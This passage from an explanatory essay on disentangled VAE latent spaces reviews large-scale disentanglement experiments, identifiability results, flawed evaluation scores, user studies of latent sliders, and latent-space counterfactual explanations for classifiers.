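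Training penalises dependence between codes with noise added, but researchers usually interpret the encoder's means, which have no added noise. The means can be dependent even when the noisy codes are independent. Suppose the means in two dimensions are always equal, with a variance of 0.1, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9. The noisy codes have a correlation of only 0.1, but the means have a correlation of 1. Locatello and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained models, where stronger penalties made the noisy codes less dependent and the means more dependent with most methods.

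### Twelve thousand models

To test whether such methods work in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They compared six methods, including β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. A random seed fixes a network's starting weights and the other random choices in training. All models had the same architecture and ten latent dimensions. The seven datasets contained simple artificial shapes, toy objects and cars, with known factors of variation such as position, size and orientation. Six scores, including the mutual information gap, measured how well the latent dimensions separated these factors.

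No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. The method and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. In many cases, a run with a poor penalty strength and a lucky seed beat one with a good penalty strength and an unlucky seed. If one training run produces a dimension that encodes only thickness, a researcher therefore can't expect the next run to do the same.

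Retraining would matter less if we could recognise the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues checked whether the reconstruction error, the KL term, the evidence lower bound or the total correlation could be used to identify them, and found no clear pattern. They also tried choosing a method and penalty strength on a labelled dataset and using them elsewhere. The table shows how often these settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model.

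| Settings chosen with | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| A different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The 80.7% figure is of little use to someone without labels, because choosing the settings required labels for the same dataset. On a different dataset, the choice was only slightly better than chance. Locatello and colleagues fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other strengths. But a user with unlabelled data would have no reliable way to find them.

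They also tested whether a classifier needs fewer examples to recognise the factors when a code scores higher for separating them. They compared accuracy after 100 examples with accuracy after 10,000 and found no reliable advantage for higher-scoring codes. They did not test whether people found those codes easier to interpret.

A larger version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covers over 14,000 models and adds photographs of a robotic arm. The conclusions about random seeds and labels stayed the same. The different scores also gave systematically different results, partly because they define separation differently. Some measure whether each dimension holds only one property, and others measure whether each property sits in only one dimension.

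### Labels that fix the axes

In the 45-degree example, a few labels would be enough to find the direction of thickness. Thickness is a weighted sum of *u* and *v* with two unknown weights, so we can solve for both by measuring the thickness of two strokes whose codes point in different directions. A bent latent space would need more labels, since the direction of thickness may change from place to place.

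Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, use labels to divide the latent space into two parts. Their Aux-VAE reserves one dimension for each property that someone has measured, and leaves the remaining dimensions for everything else. If *a*₁ to *a*_d are the measured properties of an image and *n* is the number of training images, the prior for its code is

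$$p(z|a) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} \mathcal{N}\!\left(z_j;\, a_j, \tfrac1n\right) \prod_{j>d} \mathcal{N}(z_j;\, 0, 1).$$

With thousands of images, 1/*n* is tiny, so each reserved dimension has to stay close to its measured property. Further penalties reduce each property's correlation with the dimensions reserved for other properties and with the unreserved dimensions.

Ganguli and colleagues tested this on simulated telescope images of galaxies with five known properties: brightness, radius, two measures of distortion, and blur. To calculate a score, they divided each property's strongest correlation with any one dimension by the sum of its correlations with all dimensions, ignoring signs. In the stroke example, thickness has a correlation of 0.71 with both *u* and *v*, so the score is 0.5, while perfectly separate dimensions would score 1. With all five properties as labels, the Aux-VAE scored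 0.88 and an earlier method that also uses labels scored 0.65. A β-VAE without labels scored 0.48.

The comparison somewhat favours the Aux-VAE, since its training directly rewards much of what the score measures. In a more informative test, the model received labels for only the radius and the two distortions. Those three properties had clear dimensions of their own, but brightness was spread across several of the dimensions not reserved for a labelled property. So labelling some properties does not automatically separate the others.

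### Gradient routing on MNIST

Labels can also shape a latent space without appearing in the training objective. Gradient routing controls which parts of a network learn from which data by blocking the error signal on its way back. One of its developers applied it to an MNIST VAE with ten latent dimensions, one for each digit. When the network processed a 5, the decoder received all ten latent values, but the error signal could return to the encoder only through the dimension assigned to 5.

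The model was trained with an ordinary VAE objective, which didn't require the dimension assigned to the digit 5 to be large for a 5. Even so, choosing the dimension with the largest value identified the digit 92.58% of the time. The encoder sometimes represented a 5 with a negative number, which the developer fixed by setting negative values to zero. The reconstructions were mediocre, and it took several training runs to get a model that worked well enough for a demonstration.

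A critic objected that this makes a model interpretable by imposing an interpretation on it, much like joining ten separate autoencoders. The developer replied that the digits presumably share some of the encoder's computation, but agreed that the model was not practically useful. The critic is right that the labels determined what the dimensions meant, since the program used each image's label to select which signals to block. The labels gave only the digit's class, so thickness and slant had no dimensions of their own, and the digit dimensions had to represent that variation too.

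### Weaker kinds of information

Knowing something about the circumstances of an image is sometimes enough to separate the properties. Suppose we know who wrote each stroke. For one writer, thickness *t* has a variance of 4 and slant *s* a variance of 1, and for a second writer these are swapped. Within the first writer's strokes, *u* and *v* both have a variance of 2.5 and a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. Requiring the latent dimensions to be independent for each writer separately therefore rules out *u* and *v* but allows *t* and *s*.

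Researchers call a variable such as the writer an auxiliary variable. Khemakhem and colleagues introduced the identifiable VAE in 2020. It gives the latent dimensions a different prior for each value of the auxiliary variable, and under suitable conditions these dimensions are provably identifiable. However, the proof does not guarantee that training succeeds. Ganguli and colleagues cite a later study in which these models sometimes ignored the image, which can lead to posterior collapse.

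Pairs of images are another source of information. Suppose two strokes have the same slant, but one is thicker by one standard deviation. The strokes differ in only one of the coordinates *t* and *s*, but they differ by 0.71 in both *u* and *v*. A method that looks for codes in which few numbers change within a pair will therefore favour *t* and *s*. Someone has to know that the two images share a property, but nobody has to measure or name the thickness. Video can provide similar information, because some properties of a scene change between frames while others stay the same.

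### Assumptions about the decoder

One can also restrict how the latent dimensions act on the pixels. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define factors by their effects on the data instead of their statistical distribution. In the strictest version, two factors are independent if no pixel responds to both:

$$\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial z_i}\cdot\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for every pixel } k,$$

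where *g* is the function that produces the image. Matthes and colleagues also require that no factor can be divided further into parts that act on separate pixels. If a learned decoder satisfies the same condition and reproduces the images, it recovers the true factors, up to their order and the way each one is expressed internally.

In images with one digit on the left and another on the right, a latent dimension that mixed the two digits would change pixels on both sides, so the condition rules it out. This works even if the digits' thicknesses are correlated because someone who draws a thick digit on the left usually draws a thick one on the right too. A method that looked for statistical independence could go wrong in that case.

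The condition does not separate a digit's thickness from its slant, since both change pixels along the edges of the stroke. Matthes and colleagues prove a similar result, under further conditions, for two factors that affect overlapping sets of pixels when neither set contains the other. A straight stroke meets this weaker requirement only narrowly, because thickening it changes pixels near its centre that turning does not, and turning it moves ink at its tips that thickening hardly affects. Assumptions about the decoder thus seem better suited to separating objects than properties of one object.

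### Consistent axes and correct axes

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if repeated training produces the same latent dimensions, apart from simple changes. It is structurally identifiable if those dimensions match the factors that produced the data. In the example with overlapping pixel changes, a VAE would favour *u* and *v* in every run, so its dimensions would be consistent but would not match thickness and slant.

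Nelson and colleagues show that a decoder that roughly preserves distances makes latent spaces consistent, up to a rotation, reflection or shift. If two autoencoders reproduce the same images and neither decoder stretches distances, the distances between codes must agree in both latent spaces, so only such a rigid change can separate them. Their bound on the remaining mismatch is proportional to

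$$\sqrt{2L + L^2},$$

where 1 + *L* limits how much the decoder can locally stretch or shrink distances. The square root is 0 when *L* = 0, about 0.14 when *L* = 0.01, and 0.46 when *L* = 0.1, so the guarantee weakens quickly as distortion increases.

To find a particular rotation, researchers can apply independent component analysis (ICA) to the codes after training. ICA rescales the codes so that they are uncorrelated with equal variances, then finds the rotation that makes the individual coordinates as far from normally distributed as possible. This works because sums of independent numbers tend to be closer to normally distributed than the numbers themselves. If thickness and slant are spread evenly over a square, and *u* and *v* form a diamond, ICA can rotate the diamond back into the square. If thickness and slant are both normally distributed, the rescaled cloud is round and looks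 the same under every rotation, so ICA cannot identify the right one.

This is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. Their mixed description of evenly spread factors has to bend the latent space, and such bending is limited if the decoder nearly preserves distances. To guarantee that ICA finds the true factors, Nelson and colleagues have to assume that the process that produced the data also nearly preserves distances, that the factors are independent and not normally distributed, and that reconstruction is perfect.

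The average scores below compare a plain autoencoder followed by ICA with other methods on four datasets with known factors. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Each dimension holds one property | The code contains the properties | Each property is in one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Plain autoencoder with ICA | **0.65** | **0.83** | 0.40 |

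ICA raised the score for keeping properties apart from 0.39 to 0.65, though it still spread many properties over several dimensions. Nelson and colleagues took the results for β-VAE and β-TCVAE from an earlier study. On photographs of a robotic arm, the only real images among the four datasets, β-TCVAE separated the properties better than ICA, scoring 0.51 against 0.44. ICA uses no labels, but Nelson and colleagues used labelled data to choose the autoencoder's settings. The results therefore show how well the method can perform with well-chosen settings, but not how a user without labels would choose them.

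They also tested whether the choice of axes can matter when the information is the same. A large autoencoder for microscope images of cells produced the codes, and a classifier used them to predict whether researchers had altered a particular gene. They trained the classifier on some batches of experiments and tested it on others. For the gene CYP11B1, its score (the area under the curve) was 0.692 with rescaled codes, 0.709 after the ICA rotation and 0.678 after a random one. ICA gave the best score for all six genes tested, though the gains over rescaling alone were small. A random rotation preserves all the information in a code, so the lower score after it shows that the choice of axes can affect a classifier that examines one dimension at a time.

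### Scores that can mislead

Researchers often use a single score to judge whether a method found the right axes. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Guards the Guardians?* how several common scores go wrong. They built codes directly from known factors, without training a network, so they knew in advance which codes were entangled.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a popular score, pairs each factor with a latent dimension and averages the strength of their correlations. It can be high for mixed dimensions if the factors are themselves correlated. For example, a code might represent thickness *t* and slant *s* with the numbers 2*t* + *s* and *t* + 2*s*. If thickness and slant are independent, the MCC is 0.89, already high for a code that mixes both factors in each dimension. If they have a correlation of 0.9, the same code scores 0.99. Joshi and colleagues found scores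 of up to 0.97 for entangled codes.

The MCC also rises by chance when there are many latent dimensions and few examples, because some dimension will happen to correlate with each factor. Joshi and colleagues show that it grows as about √(2 ln *m* / *n*) for *m* random dimensions and *n* examples. With 1,000 dimensions and 100 examples, this is about 0.37, even though the code contains no information about the factors.

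Other scores have different weaknesses. DCI disentanglement, one of the six that Locatello and colleagues used, measures whether each dimension helps to predict only one factor. Joshi and colleagues got a perfect DCI score from a code that had lost nine of ten factors, because the remaining factor was not mixed with any other. Another common score, *R*², measures how well a weighted sum of the latent dimensions predicts each factor. It performed well in most of their tests, but it gives *u* and *v* a perfect score because thickness is a weighted sum of the two.

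Correlated factors cannot have inflated the results of Locatello and colleagues, because standard test datasets combine their factors independently. Correlation is a greater concern for handwriting, where thickness and height are correlated, and for data whose factors are unknown. For data with unknown factors, Lang and colleagues propose a score that measures how differently the latent dimensions affect the output. They recommend training several models and aligning their latent dimensions, since a property may be in the third dimension in one run and the seventh in another. A high score means only that the dimensions do different things, and a person may not recognise what those things are.

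It may also be unclear which factors a model should recover. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit, where voltage equals current times resistance. A latent dimension that tracks voltage is correct, but someone who listed only current and resistance as the factors would count it as a mixture. Similarly, a straight stroke's area is its thickness times its length, so a model could describe every stroke just as well by storing area and length instead of thickness and length.

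## Does a latent space help people understand the model that learned it?

The argument that latent spaces make models more transparent, meaning that a person can see what a model has learned and how it reaches its outputs, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that has to compress its data into a few numbers keeps the main factors of variation.
2. A person can inspect a few numbers one by one.
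3. A decoder turns any code into an image, so the person can see what each number does.
4. The person can therefore see what the model has learned.

The first premise is only partly true. Training keeps whatever lowers the error most, and in the two-pixel example it left out the contrast that separated the two categories. The third premise holds for any model with a decoder, but seeing the effect of changing a number may not help much if several properties change at once.

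### Fonts, physics and medical images

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) make a version of this argument with a font-design tool. The tool runs on a VAE trained on more than 50,000 fonts. A picture of one letter has 4,096 pixels (64 × 64), and the VAE describes it with 40 numbers. They compare this to thermodynamics, which describes some 10²³ molecules with a few quantities such as temperature and pressure.

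To make a font bolder, the tool averages the codes of some bold fonts, subtracts the average code of some regular ones, and adds part of the difference to the font's own code:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + a\,(\bar z_{\text{bold}} - \bar z_{\text{regular}}),$$

where *a* sets how much bolder the font becomes. The result is more than a thicker outline. In a capital A, for example, the tool moves the crossbar down, which keeps the enclosed space at the top open. Professional designers do the same to keep the letter legible. The VAE picked up this rule from its training fonts, and someone who uses the tool could notice it.

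Carter and Nielsen call such interfaces a "cartography of generative models," but they mostly wanted to give people new tools for thinking and designing. They admit that the design rules stay implicit in the model, so a user who sees the crossbar move has to work out why.

The bolding tool also doesn't need a latent dimension for boldness. It uses a direction that can involve all 40 numbers, which it finds from fonts that a person has sorted into bold and regular. Schaerf (2024), in *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*, writes that we usually cannot interpret the values in a latent space directly. Methods that search without labels find the directions that matter most within the space, but a person may not recognise them. If people know which images have a feature, such as being mainly blue, they can look for a direction that separates those images from the rest. Finding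 one shows that the model has learned to distinguish that feature.

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, a 2025 review, says that disentangled representations can make models more transparent by tying latent dimensions to specific attributes, and that this helps explain how models make decisions. In *Interactive Visual Exploration of Latent Spaces for Explainable AI* (2025), Metta, Cappuccio and Rinzivillo presented an interface for exploring the latent space of a β-VAE, which they hope will help doctors and other experts.

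The second premise requires the latent space to have few dimensions, and many latent spaces don't. According to Schaerf, the latent space of a GAN commonly has about 512 dimensions. In diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, the layer that researchers usually examine has 81,920 dimensions (1,280 × 8 × 8), and its values change at every step. Nobody could inspect that many numbers one by one, so the argument applies best to small models, like those for handwritten digits.

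### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three senses of "transparent": simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. He wrote mainly about models that predict labels, but we can also apply his terms to a decoder.

A model is simulatable if a person, given its input and parameters, can in a reasonable time do every calculation that leads to the output. A short latent code does not make a decoder simulatable. The decoder in Hinton and Salakhutdinov's digit autoencoder expands 30 numbers through layers of 250, 500 and 1,000 units to 784 pixels. This takes 7,500 + 125,000 + 500,000 + 784,000 ≈ 1.4 million multiplications. Someone doing one per second without a break would need about 16 days to produce one digit.

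A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This property is the closest match to the transparency argument's claim, but the argument only covers the decoder's inputs. A person may learn that one number in the code controls slant and still have no explanation for any of the 1.4 million weights. Lipton also warns that intuitive explanations can be fragile even in simple models. For example, the weight for vaccination in a linear model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

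Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. We can prove that training will reach a unique solution for linear models, but not for deep networks. PCA has this transparency, except that the signs of its components are arbitrary. The VAEs that Locatello and colleagues trained lacked it, since their results depended heavily on the random seed.

Lipton contrasts all three senses with post-hoc explanations, which give useful information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. He counts visualisations of learned representations among these explanations, so a latent traversal seems to be one too. He recommends that researchers who offer a post-hoc explanation state its purpose and show that it achieves it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still classifies models by his three senses, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow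 a whole tree.

### The data, the model and other models

If moving a slider for one latent dimension makes the decoded digit thicker, that is direct evidence that the model represents thickness. It is not direct evidence that thickness varies in people's handwriting, or that a classifier trained on the same digits uses thickness to recognise them. Lang and colleagues automated this procedure. Their version encodes each data item, changes one latent dimension at a time and measures how the output responds. They call it "decoder-mediated" because all the changes it measures pass through the decoder.

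A decoder can misrepresent the data it was trained on. Many fonts that Carter and Nielsen's model generates lack the tail of the capital Q because the model fails to reproduce it. When they increased the boldness a lot, the edges became rough and the serifs began to disappear. The data can also contain properties that no slider shows, because the model dropped them during training.

Sliders can reveal a bias in the training data. Carter and Nielsen report that in some face models, adding a smile also makes the face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training photographs. This is useful for checking the model, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a fact about smiling. Carter and Nielsen add that finding such biases takes careful auditing, and that it is unclear how to make sure an audit finds them all.

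We can also know that a slider changes thickness without knowing how the network computes the change. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) studies this computation, using causal interventions to investigate how and why different VAEs separate factors of variation. It covers six architectures, five datasets and 90 training runs.

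Drawing conclusions about another model is even harder. Metta and colleagues want to help doctors understand the models that support medical decisions, but their β-VAE only reconstructs images and makes no diagnosis. A doctor who sees a slider change the size of a blood cell still doesn't know whether a diagnostic model uses cell size.

### Matching a target with sliders

Even the claim that sliders help people understand the model they belong to needs testing. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a task for this. The program picks two codes and decodes each into an image. The participant sees both images and tries to make the first match the second by moving sliders, one for each latent dimension. The first image changes immediately as a slider moves.

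For handwritten digits, the program made each pixel either ink or background and measured the match as

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{pixels with ink in both images}}{\text{pixels with ink in at least one image}}.$$

Participants had to reach 75% agreement, which is the number of ink pixels the two digits share divided by the number inked in either digit. If both digits have 100 ink pixels and share 80 of them, the agreement is 80/120 ≈ 67%, which is too low. With 86 shared pixels, it is 86/114 ≈ 75%, which is enough. Participants could skip a target after trying for 45 seconds.

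Ross and colleagues expected people who understood the sliders to match targets more often and with less trial and error. Many interpretability studies test whether people can predict what a model will do in a new case, a looser version of simulatability. The slider task extends this test to models that generate images. A participant who knows which slider to move, and in which direction, has predicted the decoder's behaviour without calculating anything.

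The target is a decoded image, not a real digit, so a participant can do well with a model that draws handwriting badly, as long as its sliders behave predictably. The task therefore measures understanding of the model much more than understanding of the data.

### Five dimensions, easy or hard

Ross and colleagues first tried the task on two artificial datasets with five known factors each. One contained simple shapes that varied in type, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The other contained graphs of a wave added to a straight line. For each dataset they compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE, and a "ground-truth" model whose latent dimensions were the five factors. All three had five latent dimensions.

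Fifteen people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, tried all three models on each dataset. They had to reach 90% agreement.

| Data | Plain autoencoder | VAE | Ground-truth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Waves | 34% | 63% | 83% |

The percentages are the average share of targets participants matched. The differences between the plain autoencoder and the ground-truth model were significant even after a strict correction for multiple tests. The models had the same number of dimensions, so these results are strong evidence that a short code is not enough and that its dimensions must also correspond to properties people recognise.

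Comments from a small pilot study help explain the differences. One participant named all five sliders of the ground-truth model for shapes while working on the first target. With the VAE, the same person found that two sliders moved the shape diagonally. Each apparently mixed horizontal and vertical position, like the coordinates *u* and *v* in the stroke example. The participant found this confusing and had to experiment more.

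Ross and colleagues also tested a more conventional use of latent traversals. Participants saw an image and had to say whether its value on one latent dimension was low, medium or high. To help, the program showed either latent traversals or example images grouped by low, medium and high values. This task did not clearly distinguish the models. On the waves, participants who saw example images did better with the plain autoencoder (81% correct) than with the ground-truth model (65%), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

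The participants' comments suggest they did not understand the autoencoder any better. Its high and low examples had little variety, so people could match the picture to the most similar group. Some properties of the ground-truth model were hard to judge from still images. For example, a wave shifted by almost a full cycle looks nearly the same as one that is barely shifted. Layout also affected the results. In the traversals of the shapes, people judged vertical position almost perfectly but struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images. People can therefore answer questions about a row of decoded images correctly without understanding the model, or fail to answer them even when the dimension is simple.

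### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues then used the slider task on MNIST, which has no known list of factors. They tested a plain autoencoder, a VAE, an InfoGAN, a β-TCVAE (a VAE with an extra penalty on dependence between latent dimensions) and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE. The last was trained with digit labels and had a separate control for choosing the digit alongside its continuous sliders.

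In the main experiment, 105 participants each worked with one model and tried to match seven targets. There were seven conditions, with 15 participants in each. Five of the conditions had five continuous dimensions, and the other two had ten. Another ten people, all students, talked through their reasoning while using three of the models.

These are the averages for the models with five continuous dimensions:

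| Model | Targets matched | Difficulty (1–7) | Error over time (thousands) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 38% | 5.60 | 15.7 | **15.5** |
| VAE | 40% | 5.87 | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 5.67 | 21.3 | – |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.00 | 16.0 | 25.4 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | **73%** | **3.40** | **6.3** | 20.8 |

Participants rated the difficulty themselves. The error over time adds up the squared difference between the participant's image and the target for as long as the participant works on it, so it is low for someone who gets close quickly. The reconstruction error measures how well each model reproduces digits it did not see in training. (InfoGAN has no encoder that is trained to reproduce images, so it has no score here.)

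The plain autoencoder reproduced digits best, but people using it matched the fewest targets. A code can describe images accurately without being easy for people to use. The ordinary VAE did no better than the plain autoencoder, although researchers generally consider VAEs more interpretable. The semi-supervised model was the easiest to use, even though it had one more control than a model with only five sliders.

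### What people called the sliders

The students could type a name next to each slider. On average, only 20% of them could name a given dimension of the plain five-dimensional autoencoder. The names included "thickness," "rotate" and "stretch," but no two students gave the same name to the same dimension. With the β-TCVAE and the semi-supervised model, every student could name at least one dimension.

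The students labeled one slider of the β-TCVAE "thickness," "closedness," "0-1" and "2-0." The slider apparently changed the digit as well as the stroke. The PCA component that Gupta named "thickness" had a similar problem.

In the semi-supervised model, four students called the digit control "number," "digit" or something similar, and four or five called another slider "rotate," "skew" or something similar. They were less sure about thickness, calling one slider "thickness," "width" and "wide" and a different one "thick" and "line thickness." Either the model had spread thickness over two dimensions or the students could not easily tell thick strokes from wide digits.

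The version with ten continuous dimensions gave a clearer result. All five students who used it called the same slider "thick" or "thickness." This is good evidence that it visibly changed thickness, but the slider may also have changed other things. Ross and colleagues did not check this by measuring the strokes, which the Morpho-MNIST program can do.

### Ten dimensions

Increasing the number of continuous dimensions from five to ten lowered the plain autoencoder's reconstruction error from 15.5 to 7.2, but did not make it easier to use. Participants matched an average of 35% of targets, down from 38%, and the median participant matched one of seven targets instead of three. The error over time tripled, from 15,700 to 47,800.

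The results for the semi-supervised model changed much less. Participants matched 71% of targets on average, down from 73%, while the median rose from five to six. The error over time rose from 6,300 to 7,600. Apart from the autoencoder's error over time, none of these changes came close to statistical significance, so the study doesn't show that ten dimensions are harder to use in general.

The semi-supervised model may have still done well with ten dimensions because it made little use of some of them. The students gave four of its sliders names such as "nothing," "ignore" or "little." The training penalty had apparently left these dimensions almost unused, so only about six sliders had a visible effect. Even so, the students' average agreement that they understood many of the dimensions was lower with ten continuous dimensions (2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5) than with five (3.6), though each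 group had only five people.

Ross and colleagues think a latent space with 100 dimensions may be impossible to understand because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. They make an exception for models in which only a few dimensions matter at a time.

### How far to trust the results

The digit labels are the main difficulty in interpreting the MNIST results. Every student mentioned being able to choose the digit, and this alone could bring the image much closer to the target. No plain autoencoder had the same control, so we can't tell how much of the semi-supervised model's advantage came from the control and how much from better sliders. Eight of the ten students found its other sliders at least partly understandable. But in this model, which was the easiest to understand, people had decided in advance what an important part of the code would mean.

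The β-TCVAE is a better test of what a model can do without labels. Participants using it matched 62% of targets, compared with 38% for the plain autoencoder. This suggests that the penalty helped, but with 15 people per model the difference is uncertain. Its average error over time was no lower than the autoencoder's (16,000 compared with 15,700), although Ross and colleagues attribute this to a few extreme results and report a lower median for the β-TCVAE. They conclude that methods which improve disentanglement on artificial data also make models of real data easier to understand, but their evidence is much stronger for the model with labels than for the one without.

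Even the results for the model with labels call for some caution. Ross and colleagues ran 435 tests in the study, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, about 22 would look significant by chance if there were no real differences. They therefore divided 0.05 by 435 and used a threshold of 0.00011. Between the plain autoencoder and the semi-supervised model, the difference in error over time met this threshold (p < 0.0001), but the differences in targets matched (p = 0.0006) and difficulty (p = 0.001) did not. The correction is strict, because many of the tests measure related things, and all three differences are in the same direction. A 95% confidence interval for the gap of 35 percentage points in targets matched runs from about 17 to 53 points, so the advantage is probably real but could be modest or very large.

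Ross and colleagues also excluded everyone who matched no digits, which left 105 of 156 people. They kept 88% of participants for the semi-supervised model with ten dimensions, but only 42% for the plain autoencoder with ten. Counting the excluded people as zeros lowers the average from 71% to about 62% for the semi-supervised model and from 35% to about 15% for the autoencoder, so the exclusions probably made the autoencoder look easier than it was. They excluded these people because some never noticed the buttons for choosing the digit, and those failures reflect the interface more than the latent space.

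When the students couldn't make sense of the sliders, they could still succeed by moving one at a time and watching whether the agreement went up. One said this was easy enough to do while holding a conversation. This strategy may work better with a model that can draw only a limited range of digits, because there are fewer wrong images to search through. The β-TCVAE had the highest reconstruction error, so it may have benefited from this.

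Ross and colleagues found that this explanation doesn't fit all their results. People matched more targets with the semi-supervised model than with the β-TCVAE, even though the semi-supervised model reproduced digits more accurately. On the waves, the ground-truth model had no reconstruction error and was still the easiest. People also tended to improve as they worked through the targets with models they said they understood, but sometimes got worse with plain autoencoders.

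Eight of the ten students said at least once that the measure of agreement didn't match how similar the images looked. If a vertical stroke 3 pixels wide is one pixel too far to the right, it overlaps the target stroke in two of the four columns that contain ink, so the agreement is 50% even though the strokes look almost the same. Participants may therefore have failed some targets they had practically matched. This affected all the models, so it is unlikely to explain the large differences between them.

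### Studies since 2025

Metta and colleagues propose a very similar task, the "Identikit Game." The player starts with one image and tries to turn it into another by moving through the latent space of a β-VAE. The game shows a grid of previews instead of sliders. Each row shows the effect of changing one latent dimension, and the player clicks on the preview that looks most promising. Metta and colleagues trained models with 4 to 64 latent dimensions on digits, letters, clothing and medical images, and suggest using players' scores to choose the number of dimensions.

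When there are too many dimensions, the interface can select the most important ones. The program decodes one image with a dimension set to −3 and another with it set to 3, and ranks the dimension higher the more the two images differ. This identifies dimensions with large visible effects, but a dimension that changes thickness and slant together could rank higher than one that changes thickness alone. Metta and colleagues also rely on the β-VAE to keep the dimensions separate, but the results of Locatello and colleagues give us reason to doubt that it does. Metta and colleagues planned studies with doctors and other users, and acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the interface extensively with people.

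*Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) examines whether more disentangled codes are also more interpretable, using five recommendation models and four datasets. It measures interpretability with feature attribution, which calculates how much each input contributes to a result, so it does not test whether people understand the codes.

Users tested *LatentVerse* (2026), a web tool for analysing latent spaces, on their own data and then completed a short survey about whether it helped them interpret and compare representations. Such a survey can show whether people find a tool useful, but it may not show how well they understand a model. When Ross and colleagues asked participants to judge one hidden dimension at a time, they rated their own understanding almost identically for the plain autoencoders and the ground-truth models.

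## Can a latent space explain the decisions of a separate classifier?

A doctor can use a β-VAE to investigate whether a diagnostic model uses cell size by feeding the decoder's images to the model and watching its output. If the diagnosis changes when the cells in an image get larger, the model responds to cell size or to something else that changes with it. Exploring the latent space without running the diagnostic model does not show whether the model uses cell size.

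Researchers use this arrangement to produce counterfactual explanations. Each is a version of an input changed as little as possible so that the classifier labels it differently. Such an explanation supports statements like "if this stroke had been thicker, the classifier would have labelled the digit 7 instead of 1."

### Searching for a nearby code

Suppose we want to know what would make a classifier give an image *x* the label *y*′. We encode the image as *z* = *E*(*x*) and look for another code *z*′ that minimises

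$$-\log p(y'\mid D(z')) + \lambda\lVert z'-z\rVert^2,$$

where *D* is the decoder and *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the label. The first term is the classification loss, which is large while the classifier still thinks the decoded image unlikely to be a *y*′. The second term penalises distance from the original code. The encoder, decoder and classifier all stay fixed. The program adjusts only *z*′, using backpropagation through the classifier and the decoder, and then shows *D*(*z*) and *D*(*z*′) side by side.

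If *λ* is too large, the search stops before the label changes, and if it is too small, the new image may differ from the old one in ways that were not needed to change the label. Some methods measure the distance between the two decoded images instead of between their codes, as in the version in *LeapFactual*.

Searching the pixels directly for a change that alters the classifier's decision would be simpler, but it usually produces faint noise. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and every pixel can get slightly brighter or darker. Brightening the pixels with positive weights by 0.05 and darkening the others by the same amount raises the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92 and moves the image a distance of 0.05 × √784 = 1.4. Thickening a stroke by filling in twenty blank pixels moves the image √20 ≈ 4.5 and raises the score by at most 2.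 A search for the nearest image with a different label therefore returns one altered by noise that a person can hardly see. Such an image is called an adversarial example.

The decoder prevents this because it cannot draw most patterns of noise. By the chain rule, the effect of a latent dimension on the score is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_k}\,\frac{\partial x_k}{\partial z_j},$$

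so the score's sensitivity to a pixel matters only as far as some latent dimension changes that pixel.

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to alter an image of a handwritten 9 so that an MNIST classifier would label it a 7. A search in pixel space gave an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A second pixel-space method, which searches for images that the classifier labels with high confidence, gave something like an adversarial example. REVISE, a 2019 method that searches the latent space of a VAE, gave the most plausible 7. The classifier labelled all three images as 7s with very high confidence.

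### A worked example

Consider a latent space with two dimensions, thickness *z*₁ and slant *z*₂, whose decoder draws the digit 1. A classifier is supposed to tell 1s from 7s. Its score for a decoded image is

$$s = 3z_1 + 4z_2 - 10,$$

and it labels the image 7 if the score is positive. (With real networks the score would be a curved function of the code, but a straight one lets us do the search by hand.)

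An image with the code (1, 1) scores 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, so the classifier labels it 1. The score rises fastest along the vector (3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5. The shortest distance to the boundary, where the score is zero, is 3/5 = 0.6. Moving 0.6 in this direction adds 0.36 to the thickness and 0.48 to the slant, and ends at (1.36, 1.48), where the score is 3 × 1.36 + 4 × 1.48 − 10 = 0. Just past this point, the classifier labels the image 7.

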